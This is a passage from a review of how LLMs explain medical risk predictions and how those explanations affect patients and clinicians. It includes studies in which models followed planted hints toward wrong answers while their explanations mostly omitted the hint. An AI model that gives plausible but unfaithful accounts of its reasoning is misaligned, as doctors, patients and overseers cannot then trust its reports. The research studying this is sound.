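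The predictions were moderately good. The best LLM reached an AUC of 0.75 without any training examples from the dataset. With 32 examples, the best LLMs scored 0.70 and logistic regression scored 0.69.

The app's explanation is a ranked list of features, without written reasons. The ranking comes from the LLM's attention scores, which determine how strongly each word in the prompt affects the processing of later words. The software averages the scores for the words describing each feature and lists the features with the highest averages. For one child the LLM classed as severe, the top five were the COVID-19 antibody test, the lung check, nausea or vomiting, cough and eye redness.

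Unlike GPT-4V's account of the skin classifier, this list comes from inside the model that made the prediction. But it doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk, so a parent who sees "eye redness" cannot tell which it did. The child may not even have had red eyes, since only 12 of the 393 children did. Four of the top five features are also the last four of the 15 listed in the paper. If the prompt follows that order, the scores may partly reflect how close each feature is to the final question. Roshani and colleagues present the list as showing which features most influence the prediction, but they report no test of this, such as changing one answer at a time and recording how much the probability changed.

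The second tool does write reasons. Stern, Goh and colleagues, in *Natural Language Explanations for Suicide Risk Classification Using Large Language Models*, gave posts from a Reddit forum about suicide to four LLMs based on Llama 2. The prompt contained four example posts, each with a psychology professor's rating and explanation. It then asked for a rating of no, low, medium or high risk, with reasons and quotations. The paper shows all four responses to a short post whose writer describes sadness, loneliness, trouble at school and "some thoughts of suicide":

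| LLM | Rating | How the explanation treated the thoughts of suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Speechless 13B | Medium | Quoted them |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | Medium | Cited recent suicidal thinking |
| WizardLM 13B | Low | Stated that the post did not explicitly mention suicide |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | Low | Left them out, and referred to self-harm that the post never mentions |

The two explanations for a medium rating include the most worrying fact in the post, while the two for a low rating contradict it or leave it out. This may be partly because each response gives the rating before the reasons. When the LLM generates the reasons, its rating is already part of the text it is continuing, much as the label was part of GPT-4V's prompt.

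To judge the explanations, Stern and colleagues asked five PhD students in psychology to rate posts and explain their ratings, then measured how many words the students' explanations shared with the LLMs'. On one common measure, where 1 is a perfect match, the LLMs averaged 0.44–0.50 on posts from an expert-labelled dataset. The professor, who was part of the research team, also reviewed some of the output and found that the LLMs gave too little weight to previous suicide attempts and too much to self-harm without suicidal intent.

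Both methods measure plausibility, because an expert's explanation describes how the expert read the post. If an LLM rated posts mainly by their length but explained its ratings in the style of a psychologist, its explanations would score well. A faithful explanation, such as "I rated this low because it is short", would score poorly because it would share almost no words with the students' explanations. The professor's criticism is also ambiguous, because the LLMs may have given previous attempts too little weight in their ratings or only in their explanations. The paper acknowledges that the explanations do not make the LLMs interpretable and that nobody knows how the LLMs arrive at their classifications.

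### Planting and removing cues

Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the input and checking how the answer and the explanation change. Suppose an LLM estimates a patient's diabetes risk at 15%. A researcher adds a line to the record saying that the referring doctor suspects diabetes, and the estimate rises to 40%. If the new explanation mentions only glucose and BMI, it has omitted the line that raised the estimate. The test can expose an unfaithful explanation but cannot prove that one is faithful, because an explanation that mentions the added line may still omit something else.

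In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted irrelevant patterns in prompts, such as always putting the right option in the same position in example questions, and showed that these patterns can sway an LLM's answer without appearing in its explanation. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, used planted hints to test reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out a series of steps before answering. It found that these models don't always mention the hints they use.

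Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran similar tests in medicine. They gave three commercial LLMs from 2025 the same 100 medical exam questions, and in one condition they added a hint that named a wrong option as correct.

| LLM | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
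| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

Following the hint is not very surprising, since developers train these systems to take users' statements seriously. The missing acknowledgements matter more here, because a doctor reading one of the explanations would see a medical argument for a wrong answer and no sign that the answer came from a line in the prompt. The software counted acknowledgements by searching for particular phrases, so it may have missed subtle ones. Claude acknowledged the hints more often, but this did not make it more resistant to them.

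The same study repeated the test using the position of the right option as the cue, and this time it had almost no effect. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more robust or that the questions may have been too straightforward.

Reasoning models vary widely in how often they disclose a hint that influenced their answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the 12 models it tested acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 responses it had influenced, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates also depend on how responses are scored. A second scoring method gave one model 72% instead of 81%, and another 95% instead of 85%. All these figures measure disclosure in the model's written reasoning, which a chatbot may hide from the user.

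Researchers can also test an explanation by removing something it cites. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six LLMs, none of them a leading model, to answer 150 medical exam questions and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed in only 23.3% of cases. Correct answers changed less often (21.2%) than incorrect ones (39.8%), which the researchers take as a sign that LLMs often reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

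Part of this could have a more innocent explanation. If a patient has both a high fasting glucose and a high HbA1c, an LLM could use both and still diagnose diabetes when a researcher removes either one. Easy questions probably contain more of these overlapping clues, and LLMs usually get easy questions right. Wrong answers are often unstable, so they may change for reasons unrelated to the deletion. The paper's results fit this explanation, since deletions changed fewer answers on easy questions and on questions that a model answered consistently.

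Its worked example raises another doubt. GPT-4o mini cited five concepts for its answer about a newborn, including DiGeorge syndrome, which the test counted as necessary because deleting it changed the answer. But the syndrome was the model's own diagnosis and isn't named in the case as the paper summarises it, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted. The 23.3% is therefore weak evidence about how many of the cited concepts the LLMs really used.

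*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, questions whether self-explanations are faithful and whether existing tests can measure their faithfulness. It also notes that asking an LLM for an explanation can lower its accuracy. A chatbot that has to explain its answer may therefore give a different answer than it would have without explaining.

### Evidence that self-explanations carry information

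The strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues' *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If an LLM says a patient probably has heart disease and gives his age as the main reason, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger man with the same symptoms.

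They tested 18 LLMs, including models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on seven datasets that included heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence. Each LLM classified a person and explained its answer. Other LLMs then predicted how it would classify a second real person from the same dataset who differed in at most two features. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

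$$NSG = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

$NSG$ stands for normalized simulatability gain, and each $A$ is the proportion of correct predictions. If the observers were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%, so every model's explanations improved the observers' predictions.

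An explanation from a different LLM helped less than the model's own, even when the other LLM was stronger and had given the same answer. This suggests that a model has some information about its own behaviour that other models lack. It is also a reason to doubt the explanations in prediction-only systems, where a model other than the classifier writes every explanation.

However, 5–15% of the self-explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made a wrong prediction after reading them. For the larger models, the share was mostly 6–9%. The observers were also LLMs, and a patient might learn less from the same text.

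Mayne and colleagues argue that planted-cue tests rely on weaknesses that disappear as models improve, and that the tests then reveal nothing. The position cue no longer worked in 2026, which supports their criticism, but the explicit hints still changed most answers. The two sets of findings are compatible, because an explanation can describe the main criteria well enough to predict many similar cases and still omit a stray line in the record that decided the case being explained. A reader with a single explanation cannot tell whether it has left out such a line.

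### When a checkable argument is enough

A defender of these explanations could reply that faithfulness matters less than it seems. Doctors sometimes recognise a disease at a glance and work out their reasons afterwards, which doesn't make good reasons any worse. On this view, a patient needs a sound argument for the conclusion, which they or their doctor can check, more than an account of how the classifier reached it.

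An explanation written without access to the classifier's workings can still support a conclusion if the reader can verify its claims and knows whether they are enough to establish that conclusion. Suppose a chatbot says that someone probably has diabetes because two fasting glucose tests came back at 7.4 and 7.6 mmol/L and the diagnostic threshold is 7.0. A doctor can confirm the results and the threshold in a minute, and they support the conclusion regardless of how the LLM arrived at it.

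Checking the claims also catches some errors in harder cases. Anyone who rereads the Reddit post will see that it doesn't mention self-harm. But they would have to read the whole post to notice that an explanation had left out the thoughts of suicide. Even then, the right rating would be uncertain, because the experts in that study often disagreed.

A lay reader can look at the photograph of the mole and see that its two halves don't match, but they can't judge whether this points to melanoma without knowing how often benign moles look the same. Xu and colleagues suggest that doctors use an explanation to test a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form a belief. The lead author says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". Once the text mentions an irregular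 border, a lay reader may start to see one.

An LLM can cite high glucose and a high BMI as good reasons to think that someone's diabetes risk is above average, but those two facts cannot justify a figure of 27% rather than 20% or 40%. The support for that figure is the classifier's calibration, which an LLM cannot work out from one patient's data.

A sound argument for one patient's score also doesn't show how the classifier will score the next patient. A doctor could have confirmed every reason an LLM gave for one of the pneumonia model's low scores without learning how that model treated asthma.

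## How explanations affect patients and the public

The skin-diagnosis study by Xu and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether LLM text helps lay readers tell right advice from wrong. In the study, GPT-4V justified a classifier's labels without access to the classifier's workings.

### The skin-diagnosis experiment

The researchers recruited 623 people without medical training. Each person looked at 12 photographs from a pool of 82 and decided whether each one showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Half of the photographs in the pool showed melanomas, and half showed dark skin. For every participant, the classifier was right about ten of the 12 photographs, which is close to its real accuracy.

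The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four formats. The bare prediction gave only the classifier's label and its confidence. The others added a heat map of the image areas that contributed most, a set of similar photographs with the same label, or GPT-4V's text. Participants judged each photograph twice, once with the AI's help and once without it. (Some saw the AI's answer before giving their own, an order that a later section covers.)

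With AI help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The changes in percentage points were:

| Format | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures come from the December 2025 preprint. The two LLM figures do not seem to have changed much in the published version, since Xu gives them as about 13% and 21% in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about that version from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

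LLM explanations had the largest effect in both directions. Compared with the prediction alone, they increased the benefit of right advice by 56% and the harm from wrong advice by 45%. People mostly followed the AI more; if they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, the harm should have shrunk.

Wrong advice was not necessarily more persuasive than right advice, even though the loss of 21.1 points is larger than the gain of 13.4. People were right about 70% of the time on their own, so wrong advice could spoil about 70 answers in every 100, while right advice could correct only about 30. Readers of LLM text therefore corrected about 45% of their mistakes when the AI was right (13.4/30) and gave up about 30% of their correct answers when it was wrong (21.1/70). These figures correspond to a RAIR of roughly 45% and an RSR of roughly 70%, as defined in the first section. Both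 are estimates from the averages and assume that the photographs the AI got wrong were no harder for people than the rest.

The differences between formats are less certain than they appear in the table. In the researchers' statistical model, wrong advice with LLM text did 4.8 points more damage than wrong advice alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats. The experiment is therefore some evidence that LLM text makes a classifier's mistakes more harmful, but it does not show that LLM text is the best format on average.

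Most of the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points across all formats. Since moles made up about half of the photographs, this implies that accuracy on melanomas rose by only about one point. The AI mainly reduced false alarms and hardly helped people find more cancers.

### Confidence and poor explanations

AI help raised participants' confidence by only 1.5% on average. But when the classifier was wrong, LLM text weakened the link between participants' confidence and their accuracy. MIT reports that people with LLM help were more confident in their wrong answers. This could matter a lot outside an experiment, because someone who feels unsure about a mole is more likely to show it to a doctor.

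Participants also followed LLM explanations that dermatologists considered poor. The researchers called an explanation low-quality if the dermatologists' average score for either correctness or informativeness was below 3 out of 5. When the prediction was right, low-quality LLM explanations still improved participants' accuracy by 11.7 points more than heat maps did and 9.2 points more than similar photographs did. Following the poor text helped here because the predictions happened to be right. According to MIT, lay readers found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, possibly because a lay person can't easily disprove a vague statement. For example, "the mole looks somewhat irregular" fits many harmless moles, while a reader can check whether a mole is wider than a pencil eraser.

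Xu and colleagues also looked at who followed the AI most. They called people "deferential" if they gave right answers only when the AI was right, which meant they misjudged both photographs the AI got wrong. These people had scored 65.8% on their own, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. The researchers conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That is plausible, but part of the result follows from the definition. A person who ignored the AI and misjudged both photographs would also count as deferential, and people who are bad at the task are more likely to do that. LLM text produced the largest share of deferential participants, though it was not significantly larger than with the other formats.

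In a parallel study, primary care physicians resisted wrong predictions much better, as the next section describes.

### When the extra persuasion pays off

The results can be used to estimate when LLM text would help on average. If the classifier is right with probability $p$, right advice adds $G$ points to a reader's accuracy and wrong advice removes $L$ points, then:

$$\text{net gain} = p\,G - (1-p)\,L$$

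$G$ is 13.4 and $L$ is 21.1 for LLM text, compared with 8.6 and 14.6 for the prediction alone. At the experiment's 83.3%, the formula gives gains of 7.7 points for LLM text and 4.7 for the prediction alone, which match the measured gains apart from rounding. The other rows below are untested projections.

| AI accuracy | Net gain, bare prediction | Net gain, LLM text |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 |
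| 60% | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 75% | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| 83.3% | +4.7 | +7.7 |
| 95% | +7.4 | +11.7 |

LLM text raises people's accuracy by 4.8 points more than the bare prediction does when the AI is right, and lowers it by 6.5 points more when the AI is wrong. The two formats therefore give the same average accuracy when the AI is right about 58% of the time (solving $4.8p = 6.5(1-p)$, where $p$ is the AI's accuracy). At that level both leave people less accurate than they would be with no AI, since LLM text starts to help only above 61% and the bare prediction above 63%. On these figures, whenever the AI is accurate enough to be worth showing to lay people, adding LLM text raises their average accuracy further. The 58% estimate is uncertain, and would rise to about 66% if the extra loss when the AI is wrong were 9.3 points, the top of the researchers' interval.

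The calculation counts every answer equally. At 83.3% accuracy, switching from the bare prediction to LLM text would add about 40 right answers per 1,000 when the AI is right and lose about 11 when it is wrong. If each lost answer did more than 3.7 times as much harm as each added answer did good, LLM text would be the worse choice. Missing a melanoma is probably more than 3.7 times as bad as worrying about a harmless mole. However, the preprint's main results don't break down the AI's mistakes in each format into missed cancers and false alarms, so readers can't tell from them whether LLM text would do more harm than good.

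The assumption that $G$ and $L$ stay the same is a larger problem. People using a tool that was right only 60% of the time would probably notice some of its mistakes and follow it less. If the tool was right 95% of the time, they might stop checking it. Mistakes would then be rarer, but each would do more damage.

Mannocci and colleagues' diabetes classifier was right 75% of the time, and at that accuracy LLM text comes out ahead under the formula. But the formula can't be used to decide whether a diabetes app should include LLM text, because $G$ and $L$ come from people looking at photographs. The user of the invented app has no photograph to judge and usually no idea of their own ten-year risk. In this respect they are similar to the weakest participants in the skin study, so they might well follow the app more closely.

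### Asking questions instead of reading one explanation

A chatbot also lets people question a prediction, which might help them notice when it is wrong. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested this on loan decisions rather than medical ones. Each of the 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using 11 features such as income and credit history. They judged each applicant first on their own, then again after seeing a prediction from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

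One group saw only the prediction. A second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, counterfactuals and a tool for changing an applicant's data and rerunning the classifier. A third could request the same five explanations in a chat by clicking prepared questions. A fourth used a version of this chat which referred back to the three features the participant had named as most important. The last group could type anything to a chatbot that used GPT-4 to choose among the explanations and describe them.

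| Group | Agreed with the AI | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Chat with prepared questions | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Chat with the person's own criteria | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| LLM chat | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

People in all four groups with explanations agreed with the AI more often and kept far fewer of their right answers when it disagreed. Only the chat with prepared questions produced a significantly higher RAIR than the prediction alone. In the LLM group, the average RSR fell to 11%, meaning they gave up nearly nine in ten of their right answers when the AI disagreed. They were about as accurate as people who saw no explanation, although they spent almost three times as long on the study.

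He and colleagues conclude that the LLM amplified over-reliance. The comparison with the dashboard is good evidence for this, because RSR was significantly higher with the dashboard. Compared with the chat that used prepared questions, the drop from 23% to 11% was not significant, so the experiment doesn't clearly separate the effect of the LLM from the effect of chatting. The AI was wrong about only three of the ten loans, so each person's RSR depends on at most three decisions. The researchers also added the LLM group after registering their plan for the other four groups.

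The LLM chat did not improve understanding either. The researchers asked people which three features mattered most to their decision and compared the answers with the SHAP ranking. The LLM group's answers matched the ranking significantly less well than those of the other three groups given explanations. Martens and colleagues, by contrast, found that written stories helped readers answer questions about a credit model. But the two studies measured understanding differently. Someone can understand which features the classifier used and still base their own decision on others, so a poor match with SHAP is only indirect evidence of poor understanding.

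Members of the LLM group were the most likely to abandon a right answer, but trust questionnaires would not have revealed this. Their trust scores tended to fall between those of the group without explanations and those of the other groups. Explanations raised only one of the three trust scores, the one for how understandable and predictable the AI seemed.

### A friendlier chatbot and false health claims

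A chatbot's style can change how much people believe it, even when it explains nothing. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested this with 477 adults and a health assistant that gave false information. Participants believed they were trying out a new product and chose one question from a list. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy, according to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State University article about the study.

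The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two versions of the assistant, one more conversational than the other. According to a Russian newspaper report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), the more conversational version greeted people, made small talk, referred to details from earlier in the chat, and displayed its replies letter by letter as if someone were typing. Both versions followed a script, so the researchers could control exactly what people read.

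People found the same kind of false information more credible when it came from the conversational version of the assistant. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. The conversational style did not make people consider the assistant more accurate or objective, so it seems to have removed a reason for caution without adding a reason to believe the claims.

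The experiment also tested ways to check the information. Some participants had no way to check, some saw only a warning icon, some had to click a button to check before continuing, and some could choose whether to click. The icon alone made little difference. Participants who checked found the information less credible, but only 61 of the 122 people with a choice did so. Those 61 may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the group that had to check provides a fairer test of the effect of checking.

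The study provides limited evidence about risk explanations. Its assistant always gave false information, so the results don't show whether a friendly style also makes people more willing to accept true information. The researchers also measured belief and trust rather than reliance, and believing a claim about ginger for a few minutes is very different from refusing chemotherapy. Still, the diabetes app could present its 27% in either style, and the style wouldn't affect whether the number was right.

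A good leaflet can persuade people at least as well as a conversation. The University of Pennsylvania's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* describes a trial on parents' intentions to vaccinate their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Talking to a chatbot changed intentions immediately, but no more than reading well-designed public health materials did. After 45 days, parents who had read those materials were more willing to vaccinate than those who had used the chatbot. An app designed to encourage users to get a blood test might therefore do just as well with a clear page of standard text, which its developers could check once for everyone.

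### AI help compared with a web search

A patient without a health chatbot would often search the web, so a fair test of the whole tool should compare it with web search. Sayres and colleagues at Google and elsewhere made this comparison in a trial published in *JAMA Dermatology* in 2026. Lutton (2026) reports in *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* that 2,345 people looked at photographs from 127 real cases and imagined that the skin problem was their own. One group could use web searches and other existing tools, a second used a prototype AI app, and a third used the same app with suggestions that came from a panel of dermatologists instead.

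The web group named the right condition 7.9% of the time, the AI group 22.8%, and the group with dermatologists' suggestions 36.2%. In the AI group, 62.3% were confident in their answer, compared with 41.2% in the web group. If the percentages count the same set of answers, at most 37% of the confident answers in the AI group were right, compared with at most 19% in the web group.

In the trial, better suggestions in the same interface raised accuracy by another 13 points, so the quality of the advice matters. The trial doesn't show what the explanations contribute, because everyone who used the app got the suggestions and the interface together.

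The AI did not improve people's understanding of what to do next. That understanding is arguably the most important outcome for someone with a worrying mole or a diabetes risk of 27%. A person who can name their condition but doesn't know whether it needs treatment may be no more likely to get care in time.

General chatbots have done worse in a similar comparison. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes an experiment in which they were no better than Google at guiding people to a diagnosis or the right next step. Both results can be true because recognising skin conditions from photographs is a much narrower task than working out a person's problem from a conversation.

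### Why people follow the text

Xu and colleagues offer three reasons why LLM text had such strong effects. Reading a sentence takes less effort than interpreting a heat map or comparing photographs. A fluent account that leads from the features to the diagnosis can give people an illusion of understanding. And naming a feature may change how people see an ambiguous image.

The experiment did not test these explanations separately. LLM text differed from a heat map in all three respects, and also in tone, since the researchers acknowledge that their prompt may have made GPT-4V sound confident. To isolate fluency, an experimenter could give one group a paragraph and another a bare list of the same features. To test the effect of naming a feature, they could ask people how irregular the border looks before and after reading the text. If ratings rose only for the features the text mentioned,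 that would be good evidence for the third explanation.

He and colleagues likewise suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, which is the feeling of understanding something better than one does. They found that people who rated their understanding and the explanations more highly also tended to over-rely more. But people who are inclined to trust AI may give high ratings to everything and also follow its advice, and the study found that this general inclination affected all its ratings of understanding and trust. The loan study did not include the usual test for the illusion, in which people rate their understanding of something, explain it in detail, and then rate their understanding again. A drop in the rating shows that they had overestimated their understanding.

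Liao and Sundar came closest to testing a cause, because they randomly varied the style and measured the belief it was expected to change. But they could not randomly assign that belief, so other effects of the style may have contributed to the result. Their finding also concerns greetings and small talk, which the skin explanations did not contain.

An explanation's content may matter as much as its fluency. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had LLMs argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The LLMs substantially raised and lowered belief, and arguing against a theory was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. Participants rated an LLM that argued for a conspiracy as more informative than one that argued against it. The paper cites evidence that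 LLMs persuade mainly by supplying many relevant facts.

In those experiments, telling the LLM to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. The same instruction would probably help less with the skin explanations, since GPT-4V rarely invented signs of melanoma. Costello and colleagues also found that later corrections could reverse the effect of the false arguments. A doctor might likewise be able to correct a patient who was misled by an explanation, although beliefs about one's own body may be harder to correct than beliefs about conspiracies.

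Some of the deference in the skin study was also sensible. A participant who always copied the classifier would have scored 83.3%, while participants averaged 75.8% with its help.

### What happens with a person's own risk score

None of these experiments gave patients an explanation of their own risk score. Participants judged photographs of strangers' skin or the finances of loan applicants, and in the *JAMA Dermatology* trial they only imagined the problem was theirs. Someone who learns that their own diabetes risk is 27% has more reason to read carefully, but may also be frightened or look for reasons to dismiss the number. Either reaction could change how much the explanation matters.

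Ordinary life also gives people more chances to discover a mistake than an experiment does. In the survey by Yun and Bickmore, people followed health advice from LLM chatbots less often than advice from search engines, health websites, forums or social media, and they also cross-checked it less often. When people did check health information from the internet, they most often preferred to ask a health professional (40 of 132). An experiment counts an error as soon as a participant accepts a wrong label, but a patient may take the same label to a doctor, who can correct it.

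But Columbia DBMI warns that the doctor then has to diagnose the problem and also talk the patient out of an answer they already believe. The skin study included no consultations, so it cannot show how often this happens or how hard it is. It also provides little evidence about people reassured by a wrong explanation, since they may never make an appointment.

The experiments also didn't vary how faithful the explanations were, so they don't show how often lay readers notice a sign error or what they do afterwards. If the invented user read that exercising three times a week raised their risk, they might reject the whole message, or they might believe it and exercise less.

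A trial could answer several of these questions. Developers of a diabetes app could randomly assign users to see the score alone, the score with a simple chart, or the score with a narrative. The main outcome would be whether people did what medical guidelines recommend for their level of risk, such as getting a blood test within three months. The developers could also ask users what period the 27% covers and whether they have changed any medication because of the explanation. If 30% of those who saw only the score got the test, the trial would need about 1,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 35%. Developers of a popular app could recruit that many users fairly easily.

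## How explanations affect clinicians

Clinicians can check an explanation against their training and the patient's record, so a misleading one should affect them less than it affects lay readers. Some evidence supports this, but most of it comes from experiments on diagnosis. Of the tools tested in trials, GutGPT is the most similar to a chatbot that explains risk scores.

### GutGPT and bleeding risk

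Researchers at Yale and elsewhere built GutGPT for patients with bleeding in the upper digestive tract, some of whom need urgent treatment while others can safely go home. A random forest uses the health record to estimate the chance that a patient will need hospital treatment, such as a transfusion, or die within 30 days. When someone types a question about risk, the software retrieves this estimate and an LLM puts it into words. The LLM answers questions about treatment from passages in published guidelines.

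*Assessing the Usability of GutGPT* (Chan, You and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial in a simulation centre. Doctors and medical students worked in teams of two to four around a mannequin that displayed a pulse and blood pressure. In three scenarios, each team decided whether to discharge the patient, observe them or admit them. Every team had a dashboard that showed the classifier's risk score and let users change the patient's values. Some teams also had GutGPT, so the trial measured what the chat added to the classifier's output. The researchers then randomised the teams again for two scenarios about treatment, in which the comparison group could search the web.

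After 55 people had taken part, trust and the intention to use such tools had risen in both groups, with intention rising more among people who had only the dashboard. GutGPT's clearest advantage was that people found it easier to use. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems for Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding on Clinician Trust* (2024), a conference abstract on the same 55 people, reports that negative feelings about AI tools also decreased in both groups. The researchers ran no significance tests because the sample was small and the trial was still recruiting.

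Scores on a test about managing bleeding generally improved too. Chan and colleagues write that GutGPT appeared to improve knowledge, but the people who searched the web also improved. Both groups may have learned just from working through the scenarios.

Later data from the trial cover 106 people and show a similar pattern. Ratings for ease of use rose by at least one point on a five-point scale for 40% of those with GutGPT and 17% of those with only the dashboard. Ratings for intention to use rose by that much for 29% and 22%, respectively. An LLM can apparently make a risk tool seem easier to use without making clinicians much more likely to say they intend to use it.

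For *Human-Algorithmic Interaction Using a Large Language Model-Augmented Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support*, Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 31 of the participants and analysed what they typed. Teams asked an average of 2.4 questions in each risk scenario and 3.9 in each treatment scenario. Among the risk scenarios, they asked by far the most questions about a patient whose data could support either admission or discharge. Nine people had trouble reading the dashboard's charts, but seven found GutGPT's answers too long, which matters in an emergency department.

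Nine of the 16 students called the tool very helpful or credited it with expertise, compared with two of the 15 doctors, all of whom were still in specialist training. One student reported adopting its suggestions even when they conflicted with the student's own judgement. Half of the doctors who led a team said its recommendations had not affected their decisions. These are recollections from interviews of five to ten minutes, and they don't show whether following or ignoring the advice was the right choice.

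Neither paper reports how often the teams made the right decision, or what they did when the classifier was wrong. The trial's main outcome was acceptance of the technology, so it provides almost no evidence about over-reliance.

This is a pity, because the classifier gives many false alarms by design. Its developers set the threshold for "very low risk" so that it would catch 99% of the patients who needed hospital treatment. At that threshold, it correctly cleared 46% of the other patients in data from its own health system. At a different hospital it cleared only 33%, so it would have flagged about two in three patients who didn't need hospital treatment. A trial could test whether explanations help doctors recognise these false alarms.

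The wording of an answer could also matter when a patient's risk is near the cut-off. In one exchange from the trial, a user asked which factors had led to a risk of 11%, just above GutGPT's 10.5% cut-off for low risk. GutGPT described the patient's blood count and clotting as reassuring, and concluded that the classifier predicted a lower risk. A doctor who read only that answer might think the predicted risk was low enough for discharge.

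### Primary care physicians and skin conditions

Xu and colleagues did measure responses to wrong predictions. Alongside their experiment on lay people, they tested 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice. The task was much harder than telling a melanoma from a mole. Each physician looked at photographs from 12 cases, with no patient history, and listed up to three possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Most of the cases showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma, and the rest came from a pool of 30 others. The classifier was right about 79% of the time.

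On their own, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases. AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The bare prediction produced the largest gain, at 25.8 points, and LLM text the smallest, at 17.7, whereas LLM text had produced the largest gain for lay people. The 8.1-point difference among physicians was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of LLM text compared with the bare prediction ran from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the text made physicians less accurate than the bare prediction did, but it makes a large benefit from the text unlikely on this task.

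With the AI's help, the physicians put the right diagnosis first about 33% of the time, but they would have done so about 79% of the time if they had copied the classifier. However, they included the right diagnosis among their three answers about 60% of the time, up from 16%. Many of them probably added the AI's suggestion below their own first choice. This could still be useful in a clinic if it led them to order the right test.

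LLM text seemed to help physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with LLM text, compared with 0.08 without AI. LLM text also preserved this correlation when the AI was wrong, while the other kinds of explanation weakened it. This could be valuable even without a gain in accuracy, because a doctor who is less confident when wrong is more likely to ask a colleague or refer the patient.

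The correlation between confidence and accuracy calls for caution. Without AI, the physicians were almost always wrong, so there was little variation in accuracy for their confidence to correlate with. Correlation also doesn't guarantee calibration, since a doctor who is 95% sure when right and 85% sure when wrong would show a perfect correlation while being badly overconfident. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the LLM and so thought harder about each case, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

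### How well physicians resisted wrong advice

Wrong AI predictions barely changed physicians' accuracy in any format, but their accuracy could fall by only about 11.5 points, compared with about 70 for lay people. The result is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that physicians were resilient to the AI's mistakes.

Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, or roughly 380 across all physicians. If the physicians would have been right on their own in 11.5% of these cases, they could have abandoned at most about 44 correct answers, or 11 in each of the four formats. If those in the LLM group had abandoned about 30% of theirs, as lay readers of LLM text did, they would have lost about three correct answers, which the experiment could hardly have detected.

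Accuracy also misses most of the influence that wrong advice could have had on physicians. Suppose a physician first diagnoses psoriasis in a patient who has Lyme disease, then switches to eczema because the AI suggests it. Both answers are wrong, so accuracy doesn't change, even though the physician followed wrong advice. Physicians' first answers were wrong in nearly nine cases out of ten, so most of the harmful influence would take this form. A better measure would be how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

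The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which removes the difference in difficulty between the lay and physician experiments. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. They were also more likely to be classified as deferential, but as in the lay experiment, that classification partly reflects skill. Someone with an 11.5% chance of being right on each of two cases would miss both about 78% of the time, and so be classified as deferential, even without any influence from the AI. The comparison suggests that expertise protects people from bad advice, but it doesn't separate the ability to resist that advice from the ability to diagnose skin conditions.

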